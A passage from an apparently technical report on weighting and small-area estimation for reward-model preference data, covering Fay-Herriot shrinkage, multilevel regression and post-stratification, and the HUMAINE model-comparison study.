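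A language model wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well, so it was consistent, but it may still have rewarded fluent, chat-like answers. A model with no previous chat training would learn to write such answers through repeated passes over the same data. A direct test would be to train models on several Hard Panels and on several random sets of 145 people, with the same number of passes for each. If the random sets also beat the full pool by ten points or more, representativeness would explain little of the Hard Panels' advantage.

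The Soft Panel result is a cleaner test of weighting, because both models saw the same pairs for the same number of updates. Its win rate of 52.0% (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%) is a small gain. Part of that gain may arise because the Soft Panel divides each person's weight among their comparisons, while the full-pool model counts every pair equally and so gives more influence to people who made more comparisons. The true effect of the weights could also be larger than measured, because Sana and colleagues rescaled them within each batch of training pairs. This rescaling would cancel the weights completely with one pair per batch, and it still weakens them somewhat with about 32.

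### Why weights can fade in large networks

A large neural network can fit every example in its training data, which leaves no errors for the weights to trade off. Byrd and Lipton found that weights then lose most of their effect. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, heavier weights pushed the predictions towards the favoured animal. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and the predictions.

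The shape of the loss explains why. Once the reward gap m for a fitted comparison is large, the loss −log σ(m) is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 8 has the same effect as making the gap 2.1 smaller. That matters a great deal when the gaps are around 3. But a network that fits all its data can always lower the loss further by widening every gap, and at gaps of 30 a difference of 2.1 hardly matters. In simple networks, the boundary between the two choices ends up depending on where the hardest examples lie, regardless of how much weight they carry. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed this account into a formal theory of how weights affect both training and performance on new data.

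More recent work has focused on early training, when weights do help. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but did not separate the rare ones from each other until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, learning to distinguish rare classes takes longer than learning to distinguish common ones by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance, which is about three here. Weighting removes this delay, but training reaches the same solution with or without it.

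Whether this matters for a reward model depends on how long the developer trains it and whether the model can fit every choice. Preference training is usually short. OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT's reward model for one pass over the data, and DemPO's Soft Panel was trained for two. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to fade, far more than the typical three or four. Weights should therefore still have some effect in ordinary preference training, though how much depends on when the developer stops.

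Weights also keep their effect when several people judge the same pair and disagree. Suppose one member of group B chooses the less frank response and three other people choose the franker one. No reward model can fit all four choices, so the loss is lowest at a finite reward gap that depends partly on the weights. That gap is ln 3 = 1.10 without weights and ln(3.84 / 0.16) = 3.18 with them. If each of the four had judged a different pair, a large enough network could memorise every choice regardless of the weights. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their labels at random, the network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect. Collecting several judgements per pair, as Community Alignment does for its shared prompts, therefore makes weighting more dependable.

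Developers have a few ways to keep the weights effective. A penalty on large parameters stops the gaps from growing without limit and restored part of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but the strength of the penalty also determines how much the weights matter. Retraining only a network's last layer leaves a model too limited to fit every example, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights for that case. Removing examples also works, because a network can't fit choices that aren't in its training data. To return group B to 4% of the end-of-life data, the developer would keep only about 62 of the group's 500 comparisons. The remaining 1,562 comparisons would estimate the overall average almost as precisely as the weighted 2,000, but the developer would lose nearly everything the oversampling had revealed about group B.

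Developers should use survey weights in testing as well as training. Oh and colleagues trained two models to predict diabetes from an American health survey that oversamples older people and minorities, one with survey weights and one without. They scored each model by how often it gave a person with diabetes a higher risk than a person without it. Both scored 0.782 on the unweighted test data. On test data weighted to the population, the weighted model scored 0.830 and the unweighted model 0.809, though their uncertainty intervals overlapped. They suggest routinely comparing weighted and unweighted results, and using the simpler method when the results agree. For a reward model, the developer should run this check separately on group B's held-out comparisons, because they would again count for only 4% of a test set weighted to the population.

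## Small area estimation: borrowing information from other groups

A developer who can't recruit more members of group B can still use data from other cells. Small area estimation does this with a statistical model that links the cells. The name comes from surveys of counties and towns, but an "area" can be any group with too little data of its own.

### Direct, synthetic and combined estimates

A direct estimate uses only data from the cell itself. Suppose four members of group B each judge one comparison on end-of-life care, and three choose the less frank response. The direct estimate of the share who prefer that response is 0.75. It happens to match the true share in the running example, but its standard error is 0.25.

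A synthetic estimate predicts a cell's value from other cells. The simplest one assumes that group B chooses as everyone else does, which gives 0.30. Das and Lahiri (2022) used this kind of assumption in *Hierarchical Bayes estimation of small area means* to estimate vaccine hesitancy in the American states. They divided each state's adults into demographic cells. When a state's sample had nobody from a cell, they used the average for the same kind of cell in other states.

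A synthetic estimate can have very low variance because it uses a lot of data. But it is biased if the cell differs from the cells used to predict it, and more data from those cells will not remove the bias.

A regression across cells can do better than copying the majority. It might predict each cell's share from how other groups choose in that context and how the same group chooses in other contexts. Suppose it predicts 0.50 for group B on end-of-life care. A combined estimate lies between this prediction and the direct estimate:

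combined estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × prediction

Statisticians call the pull towards the prediction shrinkage. The remaining problem is to choose the weight w.

### The Fay-Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard solution in 1979. They wanted to estimate income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents. As Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, explain, they combined survey figures for each place with predictions from county incomes, tax returns and census data on housing. Their model has two parts:

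direct estimate = true value + sampling error, with variance ψ

true value = prediction + cell effect, with variance A

The sampling variance ψ depends on how much data the cell has. The variance A measures how far the true values of cells typically lie from their predictions, and would stay above zero even with unlimited data. The model assumes that both kinds of deviation are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other.

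The error of the combined estimate is w times the sampling error minus (1 − w) times the cell effect. Its mean squared error is therefore

w²ψ + (1 − w)²A

This is smallest when wψ = (1 − w)A, which gives

w = A / (A + ψ)

With this weight, the mean squared error is wψ, which is lower than both ψ, the error of the direct estimate, and A, the error of the prediction.

### Group B with four answers and with more

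In this example, A is 0.01, so true shares typically differ from their predictions by about 10 percentage points. In every row of the table, the direct estimate is 0.75, the prediction is 0.50, and ψ is 0.25 divided by the effective sample size.

| Effective sample size | Weight on the direct estimate | Combined estimate | Standard error of the direct estimate | Standard error of the combined estimate, if the model holds |
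|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.093 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 104 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

With four answers, the combined estimate suggests that group B is almost evenly split, so the reward gap in favour of the less frank response falls from 1.10 to 0.14. Even if all four people had chosen the less frank response, the estimate would be only 0.57.

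If 25 annotators each make 20 comparisons and ρ = 0.2, the effective size is 104 and the estimate is 0.70. Shrinkage therefore removes nearly all of a distinctive group's estimated difference from other groups when the group has little data, but preserves most of it when there is more. Shrinkage is a poor substitute for oversampling a group that the developer already suspects is different.

### Estimating the variance between cells

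The developer doesn't know A and has to estimate it from the gaps between direct estimates and predictions. Each squared gap has an expected value of about A + ψ, because it contains both the cell effect and the sampling error. Fay and Herriot chose the value of A that solves

sum over cells of (direct estimate − prediction)² / (A + ψ) = m − p

where m is the number of cells and p the number of coefficients in the regression. Putting this single estimate of A into the weights is a form of empirical Bayes. A Bayesian would start from an assumed distribution of true values, and here the data supply that distribution.

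The left-hand side falls as A rises, so if it is already below m − p when A is zero, the equation has no solution. The usual practice is then to set A to zero. This makes every cell's weight zero, so group B's estimate would be 0.50 even with 500 independent comparisons.

This can easily happen when most cells have few answers. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (Morris and Tang, 2011) gives a formula for the chance of a zero estimate. With 20 cells of four answers each and a true A of 0.01, the chance would be 36%, even if the developer knew the right predictions. A zero estimate means only that the data are too noisy to reveal differences between cells. Using it in the formulas amounts to assuming there are no differences, so a naive interval for each cell has zero width. Morris and Tang warn that even when the estimate is above zero, nominal 95% intervals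 from standard methods may contain the true value only 50–80% of the time.

Lahiri and Pramanik (2011), in *Discussion of "Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization"*, examined the US Census Bureau's state estimates of child poverty. They found that a standard method estimated A as zero for the 1997 data, which would replace every state's direct estimate with its prediction. Averaging over all plausible values of A instead gave California's direct estimate a weight of 32% and Mississippi's a weight of 8%.

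Morris and Tang's remedy is to multiply the likelihood, which measures how well each value of A fits the data, by A and then find the product's peak. The product is zero when A is zero, so the peak must lie above zero. In the 1997 data, this gave California's direct estimate a weight of 40%, somewhat more than the full calculation did. Lahiri and Pramanik suggest multiplying by √A as a compromise, and Morris and Tang note in their *Rejoinder* (2011) that smaller powers of A produce more shrinkage.

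Hierarchical Bayes, which averages over plausible values of A, also avoids the zero estimate. The choice of method can matter a great deal when there are few cells. In Datta and Ghosh's example of family incomes in 15 southeastern states, a plug-in estimate of A implies that states typically differ from their predictions by about $440, while averaging over plausible values of A implies about $1,440.

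### Estimating the sampling variance

The model also treats the sampling variance ψ as known, which is a problem in the smallest cells. If all four members of group B chose the same response, the usual formula p(1 − p)/n would give a variance of zero and therefore a weight of 1, so the least reliable kind of estimate would not be shrunk at all. At a true share of 0.75, this would happen about a third of the time. Using 0.25 divided by the effective size, as in the table, avoids the problem but shrinks the estimates slightly too much.

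Health surveys have the same problem. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) reports that in 12 of 300 areas, the variance estimate was missing, zero or close to zero. The researchers gave each of these areas an invented cluster of respondents with the same prevalence as the surrounding region. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (2026) proposes a correction that software can apply without expert help, and uses data on child malnutrition in Zambia to show that the correction can change a study's conclusions.

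### The unit-level model

The Fay-Herriot model needs only one direct estimate and one variance per cell. A unit-level model uses the individual answers. The standard version, from Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988), is

answer j in cell i = prediction from that answer's features + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ is an effect shared by all answers in the cell, with variance σᵥ², and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation, with variance σₑ². With nᵢ answers in the cell, the weight on the cell's own data is

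σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²/nᵢ)

This is the Fay-Herriot weight with σᵥ² in place of A and σₑ²/nᵢ in place of ψ. The model estimates σₑ² from all cells together, so a cell with four identical answers no longer gets a variance of zero. The model can also use features of each comparison, such as the difference in length between the two responses. If the less frank responses shown to group B were shorter, the model could separate a preference for shorter responses from a preference about frankness.

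In return, the developer needs to know the average of those features in the target population for each cell. The basic model also treats answers in the same cell as independent given the cell effect, so it shrinks estimates too little when each annotator makes many comparisons, unless the developer adds an effect for each annotator. The model is designed for continuous measurements such as incomes, so choices between two responses need a logistic version.

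### Lower average error, but not in every cell

The statistician Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that shrinkage can beat direct estimates of three or more means on total squared error, whatever the true values are. The result assumes normal errors with a known, equal variance. Datta and Ghosh give the expected total when the true values also follow the model, A is unknown and every cell has the same ψ:

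total squared error = ψ × [m − (m − p − 2) × ψ/(A + ψ)]

The direct estimates have a total expected squared error of mψ, where m is the number of cells and ψ is the sampling variance of each estimate. Suppose there are 20 cells with four answers each, and the true cell values have a variance of A = 0.01. The formula then gives a 73% reduction in total squared error from shrinking the estimates towards a common mean. The typical error per cell falls from 0.25 to 0.13.

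The guarantee does not extend to each cell. For a cell whose true value lies a distance d from its prediction, the mean squared error of the combined estimate is w²ψ + (1 − w)²d². This exceeds ψ, the error of the direct estimate, when

d² > 2A + ψ

With four answers, shrinkage increases the error only for cells more than 29 percentage points from their predictions. Group B is 25 points away, so its typical error falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22. But the combined estimate is always too low, because it can't exceed 0.57, whereas direct estimates would scatter on both sides of 0.75. With an effective sample size of 104, the threshold drops to 15 points. Shrinkage then raises Group B's typical error from 0.049 to 0.063, even though the combined estimate looks much better than it did with four answers.

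Shrinkage improves the estimates for most cells. The estimates it makes worse are those for the groups that differ most from their predictions, and these groups were the reason for collecting separate data.

### Intervals for unusual groups

Over-shrinkage means pulling estimates closer to the predictions than the true differences between cells justify. It can happen when the estimate of A is too low, or when a single A describes most cells well but a few badly. Over-shrinkage also makes the intervals for unusual cells misleading.

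With four answers, the model's 95% interval for group B runs from 0.35 to 0.72 and misses the true share of 0.75. The interval would include that share only if all four people chose the less frank response, which would happen 32% of the time. With an effective size of 104, it would include the true share about 87% of the time.

*Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (Lei and Si, 2025) found the same pattern in a simulation where the model gave the most weight to shares near 0.5. The model's 95% intervals contained the true share at least 95% of the time only when that share was between about 0.24 and 0.75. Averaged over all possible shares from 0 to 1, the intervals contained the true share 81% of the time with five answers per group and 88% with 50.

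Lei and Si adapt FAB, which stands for "frequentist, assisted by Bayes". An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true value on each side. FAB uses the model to divide that 5% unequally. This makes intervals shorter for groups near their predictions and longer for groups far from them, while aiming for 95% coverage in every group. Coverage is exact for normal data. For proportions, Lei and Si's intervals improve on the usual ones but are wider.

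A model can also estimate from the data how much to borrow. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, simulated an American mathematics test and estimated average scores for racial groups with fewer than 62 sampled students in a state. They compared a standard unit-level model with one that gives each regression coefficient its own variance between states, so that it borrows less for coefficients that differ more between states.

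| States in the simulation | Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Standard | 72% | 6.3 |
| Similar | Adaptive | 93% | 13.6 |
| Dissimilar | Standard | 50% | 8.4 |
| Dissimilar | Adaptive | 93% | 13.5 |

The standard model gave better estimates but much worse intervals. Its coverage was poor even though Yavuz and Kaplan generated the data with the same regression slopes in every state, as the model assumes. A developer working with preference data who needs one number for each of many cells may still prefer the standard model, but one who wants to know whether group B differs from everyone else needs reliable intervals.

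*Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes models that shrink most areas' estimates strongly toward their predicted values but leave the few unusual ones almost unchanged. These models would suit group B if it had enough data. With four answers, its direct estimate is only one standard error from the prediction, so no model could identify the group as unusual from those answers alone.

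### Tests on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues at Amazon applied the combined estimate to language model evaluation in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). They estimated how accurately four small language models answered questions on particular topics, using a dozen multiple-choice datasets, including tests of medicine, general knowledge and common sense. They divided the datasets by topic or task, and where a dataset had no topics, they grouped questions with similar wording.

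They repeatedly drew small samples of questions, with at least ten from each reasonably large topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset. Their regression predicted accuracy from the topic's text, the language model's confidence, the model and the task. They combined these predictions with the direct estimates using the weight A / (A + ψ). They split the sample in two and used each half to make predictions for the other, so that the regression didn't predict results it had been fitted to.

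Over 1,000 repetitions, the combined estimates had a mean squared error on average 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression. Their 95% intervals were 20% narrower than the direct ones and had at least 90% coverage in most cases. The gains depended on the amount of data per topic. On text-generation tasks from a collection with mostly large topics, the combined estimate did slightly worse than the direct one, with an error of 0.0016 against 0.0010.

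These results support using shrinkage to fill in a table of many cells. They are weaker evidence for a case like group B, because the figures are averages over topics and the outcome was whether an answer was correct, not which response someone preferred.

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) extends shrinkage by first using human labels to correct a model's predictions, then shrinking each estimate by its own amount. *HARP* (2026) uses shrinkage to choose data for fine-tuning language models. It measures the effects of some groups of training examples, interpolates the effects of the rest and shrinks the interpolated values. Its mathematics includes a separate term for interpolation bias, which shrinkage does not remove.

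### Better predictions

The most effective remedy for over-shrinkage is a better prediction, because pulling an estimate towards a nearly correct value does little harm. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) measures how much the prediction matters by estimating the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from 932 questions, about 27 per type. The typical error of direct estimates was 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them towards a common average barely reduced this error. Using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, both to adjust the direct estimates and to predict each task type's accuracy, cut the error to 6.1 points. Grouping related task types brought it down to 5.9.

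A predictor that works well on individual questions may still fail to predict differences between cells. Kawano and colleagues also tried the answers of two older models as predictors, one general and one specialised in mathematics. Both predicted about equally well which questions phi-4 would get right. But the specialist did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its average accuracy on each task type was a poor guide to phi-4's, and its answers helped much less than the general model's.

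A useful predictor for group B would track how groups differ on end-of-life care. Suppose the developer finds that groups' choices on serious illness, a more common subject, predict their choices on end-of-life care well. The prediction for group B rises to 0.68, and A falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. With the same four answers, the combined estimate is 0.68 and its standard error is 0.049, the same as for a direct estimate from an effective 104 comparisons. Nearly all of this precision comes from assuming that group B follows the same pattern as other groups. The four answers get only 4% of the weight, so they could hardly correct the prediction if it were wrong.

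Kawano and colleagues also tested shrinkage on PRISM, using 6,837 of its 68,371 ratings to estimate average satisfaction for 63 combinations of language model and conversation type, rather than for groups of people. The typical error fell from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale when they used features of the conversations and a language model's predictions of the ratings. They were estimating the average of the ratings already in PRISM, so their uncertainty intervals do not account for PRISM's 1,500 participants being a sample themselves.

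A developer who has no true values can check whether shrinkage helped by comparing the model's estimates with direct estimates from held-out data. Because the held-out estimates also contain sampling error, this check overstated the chosen model's error by a factor of four in the PRISM test. Kawano and colleagues subtract an estimate of that extra error and correct for the overlap between the two sets of estimates. Their adjusted figure was within 7% of the truth on average. The check assumes a probability sample, as do the direct estimates it relies on. When the researchers sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the normal rate and ignored this in the analysis, the bias persisted however many ratings they collected.

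### Benchmarking to a reliable total

*Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances* (2015) points out that shrunken estimates for the parts of a population may not add up to the direct estimate for the whole. Survey statisticians often adjust the parts so that they do, and call this benchmarking, which is unrelated to testing models on benchmarks.

Suppose an earlier, much larger collection did not record annotators' groups but showed that 31.8% of people choose the less frank response on end-of-life care. The developer's estimates are 0.53 for group B, from four answers, and 0.30 for everyone else. Weighted by population, they give

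0.04 × 0.53 + 0.96 × 0.30 = 30.9%

The simplest correction multiplies both estimates by 31.8/30.9 so that the total matches. This raises everyone else's share to 0.31 and group B's to 0.55, still far below the true 0.75. The correction restores little of what shrinkage removed from group B's estimate because the group is a small part of the total.

The developer could instead attribute the whole discrepancy to group B's estimate, the less certain of the two. That would give (0.318 − 0.288) / 0.04 = 0.75, which is correct in this example because the total and everyone else's share are both exact. In practice both would contain some error, and dividing by 0.04 multiplies any error in the total by 25. If the true total were 30.8% instead of 31.8%, the same calculation would put group B at 0.50.

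## Multilevel models of preferences and post-stratification

A multilevel preference model adapts the unit-level model to choices between two responses. It extends the Bradley-Terry model by letting the value people place on a quality such as frankness vary by group, context and the combination of the two.

### Group, context and interaction effects

Take pairs of responses that differ only in frankness, always by the same amount. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives everyone the same reward gap for such a pair. The multilevel version gives an annotator from group g who judges a pair in context c the gap

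gap = μ + α(g) + β(c) + γ(g, c)

Here μ is a baseline. The group effect α is how much more a group values frankness in every context, and the context effect β is how much more every group values it in a particular context. The interaction γ applies to a single cell. The chance of choosing the franker response is still σ(gap). If each annotator makes many comparisons, the model also needs an effect for each annotator.

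These effects must involve a quality on which the responses differ, because a general tendency to score high or low cancels out when responses are compared.

Suppose 60% of people choose the franker response outside end-of-life care, both in group B and outside it. The baseline is then 0.41 and the group effect is zero. On end-of-life care, 70% of people outside group B choose the franker response, so their gap is 0.85 and the context effect is 0.44. A model without interactions would predict the same gap for group B. The group's true gap is −1.10, so the interaction is −1.95 and accounts for the whole difference between group B and everyone else.

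### Partial pooling

A developer could estimate each cell separately, which is called no pooling, or assume that all groups are alike, which is complete pooling. Partial pooling lies between them. The model assumes that effects of each kind follow a common normal distribution with a mean of zero:

α(g) ~ N(0, σ_α²), β(c) ~ N(0, σ_β²), γ(g, c) ~ N(0, σ_γ²)

It estimates the three standard deviations from the data and shrinks each effect towards zero, much as the Fay-Herriot weight does.

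Suppose interactions have a standard deviation of 0.4, or about ten percentage points near an even split. The table shows what the model would estimate for group B on end-of-life care if the other effects were known exactly and a quarter of the group's choices were for the franker response.

| Independent comparisons in the cell | Estimated interaction | Estimated share choosing the franker response |
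|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 64% |
| 104 | −1.51 | 34% |
| 500 | −1.83 | 27% |

The true share is 25%. The true interaction is nearly five standard deviations from zero, so the model needs a lot of data before its estimate comes close to it.

### Which effects sparse data can identify

In the original random sample of 20,000 comparisons, the group effect rests on about 800 comparisons and has a standard error of 0.07. The context effect rests on about 100 and has a standard error of 0.22. The interaction rests on only four and has a standard error of about 1.2. Sparse data can therefore show whether a group likes frankness in general and whether people want more of it in one context, but not whether that context affects one group differently.

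The standard deviation of the interactions is also hard to estimate. A single unusual cell gives one interaction, which can't show how much interactions vary. Ten groups and 20 contexts give 200 interactions, which can show their typical size even if each is too noisy to interpret alone.

Data cannot determine some quantities in the model, however much the developer collects. *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, a chapter from the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, explains that adding a constant to every effect of one kind and subtracting it from every effect of another leaves the predictions unchanged. Only the assumed distributions set the zero point for each kind of effect. A developer should therefore interpret differences between groups rather than the value of a single group's effect.

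The theory for such models is also incomplete. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets aside effects that depend on who is judging because many of the statistical foundations "remain largely open". The models can also be slow to fit. *Fast methods for posterior inference of two-group normal-normal models* (Greengard, Hoskins and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard methods take hours on tens of thousands of survey responses. Its faster algorithm takes seconds but assumes normally distributed outcomes, so it doesn't directly apply to choices between two responses.

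### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) uses a model of this kind to describe a population. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, introduced the approach and tested it on American pre-election polls. Unlike ordinary post-stratification, MRP can make a prediction for a cell with no respondents. It has four steps:

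1. Divide the population into cells by every combination of the chosen characteristics.
2. Fit a multilevel regression to the individual answers.
3. Use the regression to predict the average answer in each cell.
4. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its number of people in the population.

If N is a cell's population and ŷ its predicted answer, the estimate is

sum of N × ŷ over the cells / sum of N over the cells

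For a subgroup, the sums cover only that subgroup's cells. Ordinary regression could supply the predictions in the third step, but Gelman explains in a later review that these predictions can be highly variable because of the large number of possible interactions.

With four comparisons from group B, the model above estimates that 64% of the group and 70% of everyone else choose the franker response on end-of-life care. MRP combines these into

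0.04 × 64% + 0.96 × 70% = 69.8%

The true figure is 68.2%, so the estimated total is off by less than two percentage points, even though the estimate for group B is off by 39. An accurate total is therefore no evidence that the estimates for small groups are accurate.

### The Xbox election study

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of MRP. It used a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election, with 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18–29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested that Mitt Romney, who lost the election, would win in a landslide.

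Wang and colleagues formed 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents, from combinations of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. One multilevel regression predicted whether a person supported one of the two main candidates, and a second predicted, for people who did, whether that candidate was Barack Obama. Both regressions included each state's result in the previous election as a predictor, and neither included interactions.

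The population counts were harder to get because the government's main population survey doesn't record party identification. The size of each cell came instead from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. These counts were four years out of date, but anyone could have used them before the 2012 election.

On the day before the vote, the national estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result, and the average error across states was 2.5 points. For groups defined by two characteristics, the median difference from the 2012 exit poll was 2.4 points. For one such group, women over 65, the difference was one point, even though few of them were on Xbox. The largest differences were in small groups such as liberal Republicans, for which the exit poll is also less reliable.

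This success depended on unusually good predictors. A person's party and previous vote largely predict their next vote, so it mattered less that the respondents were gamers. A developer will rarely have equally good predictors of a person's taste for frankness.

### When MRP works badly

A few early studies found that MRP could estimate opinion in every American state from a national survey of about 1,500 people. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested this on many more questions, using 89 that had at least 25,000 answers each. They treated the respondents to each question as the whole population, so they knew the true opinion in every state. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people and applied MRP to each sample.

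The average correlation between the estimates and the true state opinions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56. In 35% of the samples, the correlation was below 0.5. For nearly half the questions, the typical error for a state was at least three-quarters of the standard deviation of opinion between states.

Two conditions accounted for most of this variation. MRP did better when the state-level predictors, past presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives, tracked opinion on the question, and when more of the variation in opinion lay between states. How well age, sex, race and education predicted individual answers made little difference. The state-level predictors matter because a sample of 1,500 would include fewer than 20 people from about half the states. The model pulls those states' own effects towards zero, so the differences between their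 estimates come mainly from these predictors.

The average correlation was 0.81 on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, compared with 0.51 on other questions. On those three subjects, the predictors explained 63% of the variation between states, compared with 31% on the other questions, and differences between states made up 2.4% of all variation in opinion, compared with 0.9%. In the running example, group membership explains 3.6% of the variation on end-of-life care, so the second condition holds. The first would hold only if the developer knew something about each group that predicted its views on the subject.

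In a 2013 blog post, Buttice and Highton stress that it is hard to judge the quality of MRP estimates from a single sample when the true values are unknown. A developer would be in this position.

MRP can also be overconfident. Before the British general election of 2024, the polling company Survation used it to predict a larger Labour majority than the party won. Hanretty (2024) writes in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* that the model gave almost no chance of Labour winning fewer than 418 seats, but Labour did win fewer. Companies using the same method can get quite different results. YouGov reports that its own MRP model predicted 92% of constituencies correctly in the same election, though some seats in any election are easy to predict.

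Simpler weighting sometimes does as well as MRP. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* reports that the two methods removed equal amounts of bias from national estimates on four questions. For Hispanic adults, MRP removed 12 more percentage points of bias than raking from the estimated share who had voted in 2012, and its 95% interval was plus or minus 4 points, compared with 7 for raking. Most of this advantage came from how the methods adjusted for voter registration. Registered voters were overrepresented by 17 points in the whole sample but by 36 among Hispanic people, and raking corrected only the overall figure. When Pew raked registration within each ethnic group, raking came much closer to MRP. Raking was more accurate than MRP for white adults and for people without any college education.

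MRP could also correct the age mix within group B, which raking left uncorrected in the earlier example, if the developer knew how many people in the group are over 55.

### Similar annotators within each cell

Like ordinary post-stratification, MRP assumes that the annotators in a cell resemble the people in that cell who did not annotate. Wang and colleagues note that this is reasonable only when the cells are narrow, and that they need the multilevel model because narrow cells have fewer respondents. The model compensates for the small number of respondents in a cell, but it does not correct for differences between them and the people who did not respond.

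If the members of group B who take online annotation work differ from the rest of the group, adding age or education to the model helps only if these variables account for the difference. The developer can check whether they do by recruiting some members another way, for example through a community organisation, and comparing their answers with those of the online annotators.

### Contexts have no census

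The final step of MRP needs a population count for every cell. A census supplies counts for many combinations of age, sex, ethnicity and region, but not for people's values or political views. Pew Research Center found no official source that covered all its variables, so it used a synthetic population that combined several surveys.

No census counts how often people ask a language model about death, so counts of contexts have to come from usage records. A developer would usually sort logged prompts with a classifier, whose errors distort the counts of rare contexts. The classifier described earlier flags 80% of end-of-life prompts and 1% of the others. It would therefore flag 1.4% of all prompts, nearly three times the true share of 0.5%. If the developer knows both rates from a sample that people have checked, it can recover the true share:

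(1.395% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.5%

When the context is rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the classifier actually flagged 1.2% of the other prompts but the developer assumed 1%, the estimate would be 0.75% instead of 0.5%.

Usage also changes as a product gains users and features, so developers need to update these counts more often than a census.

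To estimate the count for a cell, a developer also needs to know how often each group asks about each context, and logs may not record users' groups. The running example assumes that group B asks about end-of-life care as often as anyone else. If its members asked twice as often, they would write 7.7% of those prompts instead of 4%, and the share choosing the franker response, weighted by prompts, would fall from 68.2% to 66.5%. A developer could estimate such differences by asking a sample of users which groups they belong to and what they ask about, though people may not want to report questions about dying.

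### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, described earlier, applies these methods to comparisons of 28 language models by 23,404 people. Petrova and colleagues presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. The project evaluates finished models and does not train any.

Its 22 strata are single characteristics within a country, so each participant could belong to several:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
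|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | Hispanic, Asian, African American, White | Asian, Black, White, Other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Participants chose a subject and sent at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models. They then picked the better model or declared a tie, both on four aspects of the conversation and overall. Within each stratum, an algorithm paired the models whose contest was hardest to predict, because those results are the most informative.

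The statistical model gives every language model i a baseline skill θᵢ and adds adjustments for the participant's groups:

uᵢ = age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the scale of one. The chances of each outcome are

i wins: e^η / Z, tie: ν / Z, j wins: e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. The parameter ν measures how readily people declare a tie. If it were zero, this would be the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2η.

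The model partially pools the adjustments for each characteristic by giving them a normal distribution whose scale, τ, is estimated from the data. The prior mean of τ is 1/12. At that scale, a typical adjustment would raise a language model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 52%, so the analysis assumes that groups mostly agree unless there is evidence that they differ.

The last step weights the adjustments to US and UK census data, one characteristic at a time:

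population skill of i = θᵢ + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

Each average weights the groups by their population shares. Because the adjustments are added together, this calculation needs only the total for each group, not a count for every combination of age, ethnicity and politics. Standard MRP averages predicted answers, whereas HUMAINE averages skills first and then calculates which model would win. Its target is therefore close to the average reward described earlier, rather than the share of people who prefer each model. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the weights for politics must come from another source.

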